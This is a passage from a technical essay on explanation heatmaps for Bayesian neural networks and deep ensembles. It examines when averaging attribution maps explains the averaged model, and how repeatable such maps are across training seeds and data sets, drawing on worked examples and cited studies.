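| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Mean probability | 0.249 | 0.116 |

In the gradient of the mean logit, feature 1 scores six times as high as feature 2. In the gradient of the mean probability, feature 2 scores about thirteen times as high as feature 1. The cause is the shrinking of probability gradients in confident networks, which carries over to the average:

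$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma(f)] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(f)(1 - \sigma(f))\, \nabla_x f\big]$$

Each network's gradient gets a weight of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.0025 for the confident sample A and 0.197 for sample B. A gradient map of the posterior predictive therefore mostly reflects the least confident networks. It correctly shows that a slight change in $x_1$ would hardly move the prediction, but it measures only the effect of such small changes. Integrated gradients attribute the prediction's change from its baseline value to the features. They rank feature 1 first for both outputs, by about two to one for the probability and six to one for the logit.

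The theorem covers both methods for either output, because the proof does not require $f$ to be a logit. It does not cover LRP-0 started from a probability, because softmax is a nonlinearity other than ReLU.

Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) develops a Shapley attribution for whole probability vectors that is linear under this kind of averaging, so averaging these attributions doesn't explain the posterior predictive either. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities at every ensemble size from two to eight. Those ensembles combined different models for different types of input, so the ranking may not carry over to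 posterior draws of one architecture.

There is also an argument against explaining logits at all. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla_x g$ to every logit gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could therefore produce the same classifier but very different logit maps. They do not show how often this happens. Subtracting the mean logit over all classes before explaining cancels the shift, and the swap remains valid because the result is still linear in the logits.

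Lerma and Lucas recommend explaining probabilities with path methods such as integrated gradients, and logits with methods such as Grad-CAM whose gradients vanish when the network is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) scored methods on how well they located planted triggers and found nearly the reverse. Path methods did better with logits, and Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. Neither comparison involved averaged maps. When a prediction averages probabilities, though, the lemma supports Lerma and Lucas's choice for path methods, because averaging the maps explains that prediction only if each map explains a probability.

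### Steps that break the swap

Many saliency maps show the absolute value of the gradient. If one network has the logit $x$ and another has $-x$, their gradients are $+1$ and $-1$. The mean logit is zero everywhere and so is its gradient, but the mean of the absolute gradients is 1. The averaged map therefore marks a feature as important even though the averaged model does not depend on it. Averaging absolute values can overstate a feature's importance but never understate it, because the mean of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the mean. Averaging the signed maps before taking absolute values avoids this error.

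Rescaling each map separately before averaging also changes the result. In the example above, the two logit gradients are $(6, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with mean $(3, 0.5)$. Dividing each map by its own maximum first changes the mean to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the features tie. Dividing all the maps by one shared number, as Bykov and colleagues do before applying a threshold, preserves the ranking.

Selecting the top features in each map before averaging can hide the most important one. Suppose two networks give three features the scores $(5, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 4, 5)$. Feature 2 doesn't have the highest score in either map, but it does in their mean, $(2.5, 4, 2.5)$. Finding the top $k$ features of the averaged model therefore requires averaging the maps first and then selecting.

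Most LRP rules other than LRP-0 break the lemma's condition on the weights. LRP-ε adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of each denominator to keep it away from zero. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this replaces the ReLU's derivative of 1 with a smaller factor that depends on how active the unit is. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different maps. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x)$ are equal everywhere, but at $x = 1$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, LRP-ε scores the input 0.83 in the first network and 0.45 in the second.

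The mean of those two scores is 0.64, and the averaged model is again the same function, so its explanation could be any of the three numbers. One argument for the mean is that an engineer can build the averaged model as one large network, with the members side by side and a final layer that averages their logits. If the engineer applies LRP-0 at that layer, the large network's map is exactly the mean of the members' maps. But that map explains this particular construction, not the function itself.

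LRP-γ has a similar problem because it favours positive contributions, and which contributions are positive depends on the individual weights. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches one that ignores negative contributions, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes. Bykov and colleagues used LRP-ε for their digit classifiers and a combination of LRP rules for VGG16, so their theorem does not strictly cover those experiments. They write that the equation remains usable when linearity fails slightly, but they give no bound on the error.

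With Grad-CAM, the result depends on where in the method the averaging happens, because the method ends with a ReLU that keeps only positive evidence. If a position scores $+1$ under one draw and $-1$ under another, averaging the finished maps gives 0.5, while averaging before the ReLU gives 0. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) average before the ReLU. For each draw, they compute the weight of each feature map and multiply it by the network's confidence. They average these weights over the draws, combine the feature maps once, and then apply the ReLU.

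If only the layers after the feature maps are random, as in the VGG16 dropout experiment, averaging inside the method is the better choice. Every draw then has the same feature maps, so without the confidence factor the result would be exactly the Grad-CAM map of the mean output. With the factor, the map explains the mean of the squared probability, because $p\,\nabla p$ is half the gradient of $p^2$. Kose and colleagues, however, convert whole detectors into Bayesian networks, so their feature maps also vary between draws. An average of products generally differs from the product of the averages, so their map is neither the mean of the Grad-CAM maps nor the Grad-CAM map of the mean output.

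### Which map is the MAP explanation?

Papers that compare an averaged explanation with a MAP explanation use at least three different baselines: the weights from an ordinary training run, the mean weights of the approximate posterior, and a dropout network with dropout switched off.

Under a Laplace approximation, the trained weights and the mean weights coincide, and the averaged map will be close to the map at those weights if the posterior is narrow. For a network that is smooth in its weights, with posterior covariance $\Sigma$,

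$$\mathbb{E}_w[R(x; w)] \approx R(x; \hat{w}) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} \Sigma_{ij} \frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial w_i\, \partial w_j}(x; \hat{w})$$

The difference has no first-order term, so it falls to about a quarter when the spread of the weights halves. Bykov and colleagues' averaged and baseline maps did have similar localisation scores under the Laplace approximation.

With SWAG, the mean weights need not match any weights the optimiser visited. With variational inference, the deterministic network's weights come from a separate training run, and the two networks may differ in more than the spread of their weights. When Kose and colleagues converted an EfficientNet deepfake detector into a Bayesian network, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 90.9%. Comparing the heatmaps of two such networks mixes the effect of averaging with that of different training. The same concern applies to Carbone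 and colleagues' comparison of deterministic networks with Bayesian ones fitted by HMC or variational inference.

The explanation that one paper uses as a baseline can also be presented as the Bayesian explanation in another. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) computes its main explanation from the mean weights and uses sampled weights only to put intervals around it.

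Switching dropout off means using every unit and scaling the weights down to compensate, as *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes. If the dropout rate is $p$, a weight $w$ averages $(1-p)w$ over the random masks, so this baseline uses the mean weights. (Most current software scales activations up during training instead, in which case the stored weights are already the mean weights.)

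The map with dropout off can still differ substantially from the average over masks. For example, the logit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ has gradient $(0, 0)$ at $x = (1, 1)$ with dropout off, because the ReLU is inactive. If dropout removes each input with probability one half and doubles the ones that remain, the gradient is $(2, 0)$ in the quarter of cases where $x_1$ stays and $x_2$ drops out, and zero otherwise. The average is $(0.5, 0)$, so feature 1 appears in the averaged map but not in the map with dropout off. The predictions differ too. *Accurate Automatic Segmentation of Amygdala Subnuclei and Modeling of Uncertainty* (2019) cites several recognition tasks in which sampling the masks was more accurate than switching dropout off.

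Averaging the weights of a deep ensemble gives no usable baseline, and Bykov and colleagues left the baseline blank for theirs because, they said, its MAP solution is not accessible. But Wilson and Izmailov describe each member as the product of its own MAP or maximum-likelihood training, so an ensemble of 100 networks supplies 100 MAP explanations in the everyday sense. Scoring each member's explanation separately and then averaging the scores gives a fair baseline, because that average is the score to expect from training only one network.

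## How much should averaging reduce variation between training runs?

If all the computation were exact, explanations would not vary between training runs, because neither the posterior average nor a unique global MAP estimate depends on the random seed. They vary because the computation is approximate. An optimiser stops at a point that depends on where it started, and a finite sample of weights usually covers only part of the posterior. Depending on the sizes of these errors, the averaged explanation sometimes varies more than the MAP explanation.

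### A feature that is always zero

Suppose a logistic classifier has logit $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and is trained on data in which $x_2$ is always zero, like a black corner pixel in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Since $w_2$ is always multiplied by zero, the likelihood does not depend on it. If the weights have independent $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ priors, the posterior of $w_2$ is also $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$, however many examples there are. If the attribution is the input gradient of the logit, the score of feature 2 is $w_2$.

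| How the score is computed | Score of feature 2 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training without weight decay | Its random starting value | 1, if starting values come from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ |
| True MAP estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of 100 posterior draws | Close to 0 | 0.1 |
| Exact posterior mean | 0 | 0 |

Without weight decay, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is zero at every step, so $w_2$ stays at its initial value. The Gaussian prior peaks at zero, so the true MAP estimate is zero on every run. The mean of 100 draws has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The true MAP explanation is therefore more stable than the sampled Bayesian one, which is more stable than the explanation from the network trained without weight decay.

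Weight decay moves an ordinary training run towards the true MAP estimate, but it can be very slow. With 10,000 examples, this prior corresponds to a decay of 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w_2$ by 0.99999, so after 10,000 steps the weight still has about 90% of its starting value. Most real networks avoid large variation from this source because their starting weights are small. If the starting values had a standard deviation of 0.05, even the weight that never moved would vary less between runs than the mean of 100 draws.

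*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that any first-layer weight in a neural network attached to an always-zero input keeps its prior as its posterior, and that the MAP estimate puts the weight at the prior's peak. In the paper's comparison of two MNIST networks, the first-layer weights for the border pixels were close to zero in the conventionally trained network, but looked like random noise in a posterior sample from HMC.

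The same thing happens with any exact linear dependence among the inputs. If two pixels always have the same value in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights. The MAP estimate splits that sum equally, while each posterior draw splits it at random. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so much of the fine detail in a single draw's gradient map could be noise from the prior. Gradient times input doesn't show this noise for pixels that are always zero, because it scores them zero whatever their weights.

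Many popular approximations avoid this noise because they don't sample these directions properly. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out that SWAG, dropout and deep ensembles all stay close to MAP solutions, so they leave out most of the prior's spread. For these methods, differences between basins probably matter more.

### Variation within and between basins

*Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points with those of networks sampled around a single training trajectory. Networks from different starting points reached entirely different modes, while those from one trajectory made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. If heatmaps behave the same way, sampling within a basin can remove only part of their variance.

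To separate the two, take the score of one pixel. Suppose that each training run ends in a basin whose average score is $B_j$, and that $B_j$ has variance $t$ across runs. A weight setting drawn from within the basin has the score $B_j + e_{ij}$, where $e_{ij}$ has mean zero and variance $s$. Averaging $n$ draws from each of $m$ basins gives a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(B_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{ij}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{m}\left(t + \frac{s}{n}\right)$$

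More draws per basin shrink only the $s$ term, because every draw from a basin shares the same $B_j$. More basins shrink both terms.

The score of a single trained network, which is not a random draw from its basin, is $B_j$ plus a gap, because the map at the trained weights generally differs from the basin's average map. If the gap has variance $d$ across runs and is uncorrelated with $B_j$, the network's score has variance $t + d$, and the average of $m$ such networks has variance $(t + d)/m$.

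With the invented values $t = 0.6$, $d = 0.3$, $s = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the four options compare as follows.

| Explanation | Training runs | Heatmaps per image | Variance across repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 draws from one basin | 1 | 100 | 0.604 |
| Ten trained networks | 10 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 draws from each of ten basins | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0604 |

Sampling within one basin removes a third of the variance, and infinitely many draws would still leave 0.6. Training a second network and averaging the two maps leaves only 0.45. Sampling within each of ten basins leaves less variance than averaging ten plain networks, but fifteen plain networks would match it (0.9/15 = 0.06) with 15 heatmaps per image instead of 1,000.

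Although these comparisons depend on the values chosen, averaging two ordinary networks reduces variation more than any amount of sampling within one basin whenever $d$ is smaller than $t$, because $(t + d)/2$ is then less than $t$. Wilson's concession that single-basin methods may be preferable to ensembles for the same amount of computing was about predictions. For run-to-run stability, it holds when there is only enough computing power for one training run, or when most of the variation comes from where in its basin the network stops training.

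If $d$ is zero, sampling from one basin makes the explanation slightly less stable, because the variance rises from $t$ to $t + s/n$. This happens when last-layer Laplace is used with a gradient method, because the exact average equals the MAP explanation and sampling only adds noise.

The formula's most important assumption is that the $m$ training runs are independent. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that, after a certain point early in training, runs that differ only in batch order and data augmentation stay linearly connected, meaning that the loss remains low all along the straight line between their final weights. An engineer could save computing time by training one network up to that point and then branching it into ten. The ten would probably share a basin, and the variance would be about $t + d/10 = 0.63$, instead of 0.09 for ten separate runs.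 The heatmaps from one set of branches might agree well, but repeating the whole procedure with a new seed would reveal the remaining variation.

The draws within a basin must also be independent. Laplace draws are, but successive HMC samples resemble one another, so 100 of them may reduce variation only as much as far fewer independent draws would. The formula uses the same $s$ for every basin. If the gap and the basin's average tend to have opposite signs, a single network varies less than $t + d$. The formula measures only variation, not how close the average is to the posterior mean.

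### From signal-to-noise ratio to similarity

Experiments usually report how similar whole heatmaps are, not the variance of one pixel. The two are related through the signal-to-noise ratio. Let $\mu$ be the mean heatmap over all possible training runs and $\sigma$ the map of pixel-by-pixel standard deviations. The ratio for a single run is

$$r = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

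where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over pixels. Averaging $n$ independent runs keeps $\mu$ and divides the standard deviations by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio rises to $r\sqrt{n}$. By this rule, as Woerl and colleagues note, 30 networks raise it about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold.

Now suppose that two teams each train $n$ networks and average the heatmaps. Their averages are $A = \mu + a$ and $B = \mu + b$, where the errors $a$ and $b$ are independent and have mean zero. The cross terms vanish on average, so

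$$\mathbb{E}[A \cdot B] = \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert A \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert B \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert \sigma \rVert^2}{n}$$

The cosine similarity of the two maps is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For a heatmap with many pixels whose errors are not all strongly correlated, it will be close to the ratio of these expectations:

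$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma \rVert^2 / n} = \frac{n r^2}{1 + n r^2}$$

| Single-run ratio $r$ | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Reaching a similarity of 0.9 takes $9/r^2$ runs per team, which is 36 runs when $r = 0.5$ but only 3 when $r = 2$. Woerl and colleagues measured ratios from about 0.25 to 3.2, depending on the method, network and data, so anywhere from one to more than a hundred runs could be needed. Ensembles usually have far fewer than a hundred networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that five is the common choice and that returns diminish beyond that, but a number that is enough for predictions may be too small for heatmaps.

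In the example above, sampling one basin would make two teams' maps only slightly more similar. It would reduce the variance from 0.9 to 0.604, which multiplies $r^2$ by about 1.5. If $r$ starts at 0.5, the formula gives an increase in similarity from 0.20 to 0.27, whereas averaging ten networks per team would increase it to 0.71.

Some common experimental choices inflate the similarity, such as taking absolute values before averaging. Suppose the heatmaps are pure Gaussian noise with the same variance at every pixel, so the true similarity is zero. Their absolute values are all positive, which gives them a shared mean, and $r^2$ becomes about 1.75. Two single maps then have a similarity of 0.64, and two ten-run averages have a similarity of 0.95. Subtracting each map's average value before comparing the maps removes this effect.

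Sharing members between the two ensembles also raises their similarity. If two ten-run averages have five networks in common and $r = 0.5$, their expected similarity is 0.86 instead of 0.71. Comparing one ensemble's average with the long-run mean also gives a higher figure. It equals the square root of the similarity between two ensembles with no shared members, which is 0.85 here. Top-k agreement and rank correlations do not follow the formula, though they should also rise as $n$ grows.

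### A new data set instead of a new seed

Everything so far holds the training data fixed. Someone who uses heatmaps to learn about a disease or a material may care more about whether a second data set from the same source would give the same explanation. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem suggests that posterior averaging shouldn't make explanations much more stable across such data sets.

The theorem applies to regular models, in which the data eventually determine every parameter. Let $N$ be the number of examples, $\hat{w}$ the maximum-likelihood estimate and $J$ the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. For large $N$, the posterior is approximately

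$$w \mid D \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\hat{w},\; J^{-1}/N\right)$$

The centre $\hat{w}$ changes from one data set to the next. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that this random shift has the same variance as the posterior when the model is correct.

The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both lie very close to $\hat{w}$, so they shift together when the data set changes. For an attribution that is smooth in the weights, the difference between the averaged explanation and the MAP explanation is proportional to $1/N$, while the variation of each across data sets is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the difference between the two explanations is about a hundredth of the variation they share. In Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean are equal at any sample size.

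Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. A model is regular where its Fisher information is positive definite, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the predictions, and singular where it isn't. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular. In the classifier with the always-zero feature, for example, no amount of data narrows the posterior of $w_2$.

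In *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) show that a small addition to a regular model can make it lose regularity. Logistic regression with one input, $\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$, is regular as long as the input varies. Adding an output weight and an offset gives a network with one hidden unit, $\gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$. If $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the output is 1/2 whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, so the data cannot determine them. If $\beta = 0$, the hidden unit is constant, and a change in $\gamma$ can cancel a change in $\delta$. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) conclude that the Laplace approximation is not appropriate for neural networks. Adding the prior's curvature makes the matrix $H$ invertible, so the approximation can still be computed,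 but it doesn't make the posterior Gaussian.

More data may not narrow an approximate posterior. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, trained graph neural networks to predict properties of molecules, with a variational posterior on the output layer only. When they increased the training data from 1% to 20% of the available set, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, even though the predictions became more certain. The networks had learned to rely on features whose output weights had little uncertainty. This is weak evidence about exact posteriors, because the approximation treats the weights as independent and the features feeding the output layer change with the amount of data. But it shows that the width of a weight posterior can be a poor guide to how much the data have determined.

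Although the theorem fails for the weights, a similar one could hold for explanations, since many weight settings can give the same heatmap. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Liu, 2019) proves one for the squared input gradient averaged over the training inputs, which measures a feature's overall importance. After a correction for bias, the posterior of this measure approaches a Gaussian, and 95% intervals contain the true importance 95% of the time. The proof requires a regression problem with known Gaussian noise, a network whose width grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$, and a true function that the network can represent. It covers a feature's importance across a whole data set, which should be much easier to estimate than a heatmap for one photograph.

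### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Its posterior can then be far too narrow. Huggins and Miller (2023) illustrate this in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* with a model that estimates a mean and assumes the observations have a standard deviation of 1, when the true value is 5. With 100 observations, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the standard deviation of its centre across data sets is 0.5. In six simulated data sets, five of the 95% intervals missed the true mean, and many pairs of posteriors barely overlapped.

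They propose a test that works without deciding what the "true" parameter of a wrong model would be. If two 95% intervals from independent data sets are both valid, they must overlap with probability at least $0.95^2$, or about 90%. In this example, their formula gives an overlap probability of only 42%.

Their remedy, BayesBag, applies bagging to the posterior. An analyst draws $M$ examples with replacement from the $N$ in the data set, computes the posterior for that resampled set, repeats this many times and averages the posteriors. The variance of the averaged posterior is the average variance of the posteriors plus the variance of their means. In the example with $M = N$, this variance is about $0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$, and the intervals from two data sets now overlap more than 99% of the time.

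Bagging achieves this by widening the posterior, not by making its centre more stable. In this example, the bagged posterior has exactly the same mean as the ordinary one when $M = N$, and Huggins and Miller prove that the two means agree in the large-sample limit for regular models. If the attribution is smooth in the weights, a heatmap averaged over the bagged posterior should therefore vary across data sets about as much as one averaged over the ordinary posterior, though its reported spread would be more accurate.

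The situation is different when the posterior is a distribution over separate explanations of the data. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, consider two wrong models that fit the true process equally well. As the data grow, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one model, rather than about half on each as one might expect. Which model this is varies randomly between data sets, with an equal chance for each.

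This happens because small chance differences in fit accumulate. Suppose the difference between the two models' log likelihoods for one example has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. A difference of only 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, so one model gets more than 95% of the probability in about three quarters of data sets.

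Two basins of one network could behave like these two models, although the theorem was not written for that case. If a pixel scores 1 in basin A and 0 in basin B, the exact posterior average is close to 0 or 1, depending on the data set, with a variance of about 1/4. The exact MAP explanation flips in the same way, so averaging over the posterior reduces the variance by almost nothing. Bagging with $M = N$ cuts the variance to 1/12, because the probability of A is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 across data sets. With suitably smaller resampled sets, this probability settles at one half.

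For model selection, Huggins and Miller recommend resampled sets of $M = N^{0.95}$ examples by default, or $N^{0.75}$ if the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful. With 10,000 examples in the full dataset, each resampled set would have about 6,300 or 1,000. They typically use around 100 resampled sets, which for a neural network would mean 100 training runs, each on less data than is available. Their experiments used regression models and evolutionary trees.

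An ordinary deep ensemble may get much of the same benefit with less computation. Its incorrect weighting of basins helps here, because chance differences in fit between basins don't pull the whole average toward one of them. If half of all starting points lead to each basin regardless of the data set, an ensemble of ten gives the pixel a score near 0.5 with a variance of 0.025. But a new data set can also move the basins or change which features they rely on, and averaging more runs on the old data doesn't reduce that variation.

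## What do experiments across training runs show?

Experiments that repeat training consistently show that single networks of about equal accuracy often give quite different explanations of the same input, and that averaging the explanations of independently trained networks makes them much more repeatable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ensembles, so it is little help in judging whether a Laplace approximation, dropout or a variational posterior would also make explanations more stable under retraining.

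### Measuring how far two explanations agree

The usual measures can differ widely for the same pair of maps. Suppose two networks score six features as $(5, -4, 3, 1, 0.5, 0)$ and $(4, 3, 0.5, -2, 1, 0)$.

| Measure | How it works | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 agreement | Share of the three largest scores, ignoring sign, that both maps have in common | 0.67 |
| Signed top-3 agreement | The same, but a shared feature counts only if its sign matches | 0.33 |
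| Signed-set agreement | 1 if both maps have the same top three features with the same signs, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) | Correlation between the two orderings of all six features | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | Dot product divided by the product of the lengths | 0.20 |

Both maps have features 1 and 2 in their top three, so they score reasonably well on the first measure. But feature 2 counts against the class in one map and for it in the other, and only the signed measures reflect this difference directly. If the networks were deciding on a loan, the applicant would get opposite advice about that feature.

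For top-k agreement, the table ranks features by absolute value. Some researchers rank by signed score instead, which here selects features 1, 3 and 4 for the first map and 1, 2 and 5 for the second, giving an agreement of 0.33.

Top-k agreement also needs a baseline. Two random sets of 5 features overlap by 22% on average when drawn from 23 features, but by only 3% when drawn from 178. In real data the baseline is usually higher, because some features score highly for almost every input.

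For images, researchers often also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern. It equals 1 for identical pictures and is meant to track visual resemblance better than pixel-by-pixel measures. The signal-to-noise ratio summarises a set of training runs instead of comparing two maps at a time.

### How much single networks disagree

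Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The starting weights and batch order differed, and every network reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. In heatmaps of the logits' input gradients, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the part that changed from run to run was about 1.7 times as large as the part that stayed the same. The ratio differed between classes, but they found no correlation between it and the quality of the predictions, so a good prediction doesn't indicate that its heatmap is repeatable.

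They extended this to eight attribution methods, three architectures and two data sets. The ratio was below 1 in 40 of the 48 combinations, and the eight exceptions all used Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer was the most stable method, with ratios from 0.82 to 3.17, and SHAP was the least stable, with ratios from 0.25 to 0.42.

Grad-CAM's lead is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. On a 128-by-128 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet18 has only 4 by 4 positions, so the maps have little fine detail that could vary. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also gives all the maps a shared mean, much as taking absolute values does. Gaussian noise passed through a ReLU would have a ratio of 0.68. A ratio of 3.17 is far above that, but a ratio of 0.82 is only slightly above it.

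The ratios also have a small upward bias, because the mean of 30 maps still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Correcting for this would lower 0.59 to about 0.56.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) ran a similar experiment on seven data sets, using input gradients. They trained 500 networks on each tabular data set and 200 on each image data set, then compared them in pairs. Their most useful addition is a baseline, the similarity between one network's explanations of two different inputs. They also tried leaving a single example out of the training data, a much smaller change than a new seed.

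| Data set | One network, two inputs | Two seeds, one input | One training example removed, one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (credit risk) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit (default) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
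| Colon (tissue images) | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds share on average only 1.35 of their top five features for the same applicant, while one network's top five for two different applicants share 1.0 on average. On the seizure data, changing the seed alters the top five features slightly more on average than changing the patient's recording does. The tissue classifiers agree much better across seeds, probably because they all started from the same network pre-trained on ImageNet, which leaves less for the seed to change.

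On Fashion-MNIST, the structural similarity between gradient maps was 0.50 for two different images explained by one network, but only 0.25 for one image explained by two networks. By that measure, the gradient map depends more on the network than on the image. This may be partly because of the black background. Where pixels are black in nearly every training image, the data do little to determine the gradient, so a network can produce much the same arbitrary pattern there for any image.

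Some of this disagreement occurs when the networks also predict different labels. For 57% of test inputs in German Credit, at least two of 24 networks predicted different labels. But in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) find that even networks with similar accuracy that predict the same class for an input can rely on different features.

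### Why matching labels guarantee so little

Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can agree on every label and have unrelated gradients. For any binary classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function $g$, there is a second classifier that assigns the same labels everywhere and whose gradient equals $\nabla g$ outside an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

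The construction is simple. Suppose the original classifier labels an input positive when $x_1 > 0$, and let $g = \sin(x_2)$, which has nothing to do with the label. Define the new classifier's logit as

$$\hat{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \sin(x_2) + 1 + c & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ \sin(x_2) - 1 - c & \text{if } x_1 < 0 \end{cases}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The sine never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so the logit is always positive on the right and always negative on the left, and the labels are unchanged. The added constants have zero gradient, so the gradient is $(0, \cos x_2)$. It gives all the credit to feature 2 even though the label depends only on feature 1. To keep the logit continuous, the proof shrinks it towards zero in a thin band around $x_1 = 0$, and only there does feature 1 show up in the gradient.

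A large $c$ makes the classifier confident almost everywhere, so a low training loss wouldn't rule out such a network either. The theorem can't show that training finds networks like this. The evidence on that comes from the experiments, which point to a milder effect, since networks with different seeds agreed clearly more than the baseline on five of the seven data sets.

The example also depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients along a path that crosses $x_1 = 0$ would attribute the jump in the logit to feature 1. This could be one reason integrated gradients had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than plain gradients in all six of Woerl and colleagues' comparisons, though the improvement was modest, from 0.59 to 0.70 for ResNet18 on Imagenette.

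### Noise from the network and noise from the explainer

SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad use random sampling, so running one of them twice on the same network can give different explanations. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. In an experiment that changes only the training seed, researchers can mistake these differences for an effect of retraining.

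*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) ranks 30 features by their SHAP scores in repeated training runs and counts how often each pair of features changes order. In neural networks, 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) changed order in more than a tenth of runs. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, 37% did. Two closely related size measurements, a perimeter and an area, swapped places in 40% of the neural-network runs, not far from the 50% expected by chance. Recomputing SHAP 20 times on one fixed network never reversed that pair, so SHAP's sampling did not cause the swaps.

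The explainer's random seed can cause more disagreement between explanations than the model's seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the two seeds separately. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on smaller data sets such as German Credit, but the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones. When the explainer's seed matters more, drawing more samples for one network's SHAP scores could help more than training another network, with far less computation.

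### Which parts of training matter

Starting every run from the same initial weights only partly solved the problem when Woerl and colleagues tested it with ResNet18 on Imagenette. With only the batch order varying, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, but the maps still differed in which parts of the image they highlighted.

The improvement from fixing the starting weights is smaller than it looks. If the ratio is $r$, noise makes up $1/(1+r^2)$ of a map's average squared size, which is 67% when everything varies and 59% when the starting weights are fixed. Fixing them therefore leaves roughly 88% of the variance, if the fixed weights were typical. This figure is rough because the study's baseline ratio for this network and data set was 0.59 in one experiment and 0.694 in another, a gap nearly as large as the effect.

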